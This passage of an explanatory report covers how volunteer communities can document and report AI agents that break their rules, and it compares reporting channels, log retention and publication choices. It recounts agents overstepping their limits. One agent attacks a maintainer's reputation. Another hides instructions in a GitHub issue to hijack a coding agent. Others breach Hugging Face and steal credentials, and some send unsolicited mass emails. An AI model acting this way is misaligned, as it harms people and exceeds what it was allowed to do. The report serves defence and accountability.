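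Even instructions provided by an operator need checking. MJ Rathbun's operator and the agent itself each published a copy of its persona file, but the agent's copy lacked the last several lines of the operator's. The two otherwise matched, which is some evidence that the file was real, though the operator could have posted both.

Leaving the model's name blank is better than guessing. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, describes the agent Demir met as developed by a British government lab. The lab was only testing the agent, and the model was Anthropic's. Anyone who relied on the entry to report a fault in the model would have written to the wrong organisation.

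Reports also need to arrive quickly, before developers delete their logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Developers agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. On a 30-day schedule, the logs of an attack on 11 February would be deleted by the middle of March.

### From a community's report to a developer's fix

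A report can lead to a change in a model only if it reaches the right developer, in a form the developer accepts, with enough detail to find the agent's activity and work out what went wrong. In MJ Rathbun's case, there was no clear developer to report to, because its operator switched between providers. One company's model might have researched Shambaugh while another's wrote the post, and neither company would have seen the whole attack.

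A community may be able to partly get around this by sending a distinctive sentence from the attack to every likely provider and asking each to search its stored outputs for it. A match would identify the model without the operator's help. The search would fail if the provider had deleted its logs or the operator had run an open model at home. But it would be narrow, and the community wouldn't need to know anything about the agent's set-up.

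Existing channels for reporting AI flaws aren't designed for communities whose rules an agent has broken. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems, four of them run by developers. Each developer's form covered only that developer's products. Three of the four were for vulnerabilities, and an agent that insults a maintainer isn't obviously one. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, which could matter to a volunteer who has just been attacked. The survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with one another.

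Other forms are also written for people who use the product. OpenAI has separate instructions for reporting custom chatbots, advertisements and forum posts. In *Report Content*, Mistral AI asks anyone reporting a private chat to share it first. A maintainer who comes across an agent on GitHub has no chat to share and may not know whose model it is.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form with six required questions that prepares one report for several developers, security bodies and databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a demonstration that could so far deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its makers consulted 49 experts, but their list of organisations includes no volunteer software project or wiki. The form would suit a community that can't tell which company to contact, if the companies agree to read reports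 about agents that may not use their models.

Governments have begun to open reporting channels too. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where the public and developers can confidentially report critical safety incidents to California. A report needs little more than the date, a short description, and the reasons the incident qualifies. But the law is about catastrophic risks, so an attack on one maintainer's reputation would probably not count. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state must also review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public.

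The United States had no national equivalent at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A bill summarised in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database. Another bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), reached the House in June.

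### Has a public complaint changed anything?

There seems to be no public case of a volunteer community's report leading a developer to change a model. But complaints have led to changes in an agent's instructions and a platform's tools, and these cases suggest what makes a complaint effective.

AI Village lets the public watch AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Around Christmas 2025, its operators told the agents to perform random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers. After two recipients complained, the agents started building an opt-in service instead, according to the project's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*. Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, then objected publicly in very strong terms. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says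 the F-Word to AI*, the operators added an instruction not to send unsolicited emails.

This complaint had advantages that Shambaugh's lacked. The operator was known and cared about its reputation, and the fix was a line in a prompt. The project also published its agents' activity, so Willison, an outsider, could reconstruct how an agent came to email Pike. But the model didn't change, so another operator could give it the same goal without the new instruction.

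GitHub responded to a more general complaint from maintainers, who had been saying they couldn't keep up with pull requests. *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that their feedback shaped a set of new tools. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that a project can now cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. An AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit. The cap applies to one project at a time, so it doesn't stop an agent from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects. GitHub was still exploring controls for that.

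A company's public disclosure can also help connect separate investigations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous agent system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not then know who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it had been affected, but still didn't recognise the break-in as its own agents' work. Four days later OpenAI asked for help revoking some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

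The disclosure publicly documented the attack, but the companies solved the case by comparing private details. Hugging Face had security staff and logs. A volunteer project usually has only a public thread, so the exact text and times in it matter more.

### What to publish, and when

Openness helps other communities. A maintainer who has read about the Demir case knows that a second account praising a suspicious change may belong to the same agent. But publishing everything can spread the original accusation, show imitators what to do, and put working malicious text where other agents will read it. In AISI's test, the agent hid instructions in a GitHub issue to manipulate the developer's coding agent. A verbatim copy in a public database might manipulate a researcher's agent too.

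Accounts of misbehaviour may also end up in training data. Anderson thinks this is almost certain for the attack on Hugging Face. He doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but worries that repeated incidents could make agents more likely to form groups of this kind. The training studies had mixed results, so this risk is a reason to leave out needless detail rather than to keep an incident secret.

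A community can avoid most of the conflict by deciding separately whether to publish each part of the record. It can immediately publish the date, the account's name, the rule broken, a general description of what the agent did, and the community's response. It can keep the malicious code, private information and signs that gave the agent away in a restricted file for the platform and investigators. MJ Rathbun's persona file is a harder case because anyone can copy it. Publishing it was probably right, since it was so ordinary that an imitator could easily write something similar.

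AISI contained the incident on 28 July and published an account on 4 August, after telling GitHub and working with it to notify the users involved. The account didn't name Demir or the project, but Reuters named both on 20 August after interviewing him. In the meantime, other evaluators could learn from the incident, and Demir, a student who had only tried to help, didn't get attention he hadn't asked for.

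Delay helps most while publication could still make things worse, for example before a project has removed malicious code. It helps much less when an agent's personal attack is already online, because the target's silence leaves readers with only the agent's version. Hugging Face published while it was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data. A community can likewise post a short notice at once and add the details later.

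Restricted reports can reveal cases that would otherwise stay hidden. METR's collection includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. But outsiders can't check such reports. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive them with supposed trade secrets removed. From 2027 the public will get a yearly summary without identifying details. The summary might reveal a trend, but a maintainer can't rely on it for warning about an account that is active this week.

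GitHub's archiving tool offers a smaller-scale compromise by hiding a pull request from the public but keeping it for the project's administrators. This preserves evidence without publicizing an attack, but it also hides the maintainers' reply from bystanders. A project that archives a serious case could leave a short public notice stating the rule, the decision and whom to ask for the full record.

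Pooling restricted files creates a security risk. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is partly why FLARE-AI keeps no copies by default. This matters little for most violations of community rules, such as a rude blog post, because they reveal no flaw that an attacker could use.

### Who does the work?

Critics can reasonably object that this work turns volunteers into unpaid safety staff for companies that profit from agents. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At that rate, a project that met forty agents in a month could need forty days or more to report one flaw in each. Some volunteers have already withdrawn from open participation. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its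 reward scheme for security reports because so many were AI-generated.

AISI's own analysis supports the objection. It found that in several cases only a narrow margin separated failure from success, and that this margin depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Demir was on GitHub because he had been rejected for more than 20 internships and wanted to improve his portfolio. No developer or tester should count on somebody like him being there when judging whether an agent is safe to run.

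However, companies can't completely replace communities. A developer may detect stolen credentials in its logs, but it can't easily tell that Wikipedia's editors require approval for a bot or that matplotlib is saving an issue for a beginner. The people who hold a norm have to say when it has been broken. They mostly do this already when they close a pull request or block an account, so reporting could take very little extra work.

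Under a fairer division of work, a volunteer would only have to send one link. The platform would save the thread with its edit history, check for connected accounts and pass the report to developers, who would search their own logs, even when nobody knows which model was involved, and tell the community what they found. Developers have the staff and the data, and their customers' agents create the work. Until they offer this, a project can reasonably limit itself to saving the page and reporting the account to the platform. It might write a fuller report only when the agent has attacked someone, submitted malicious code or appeared in several communities.
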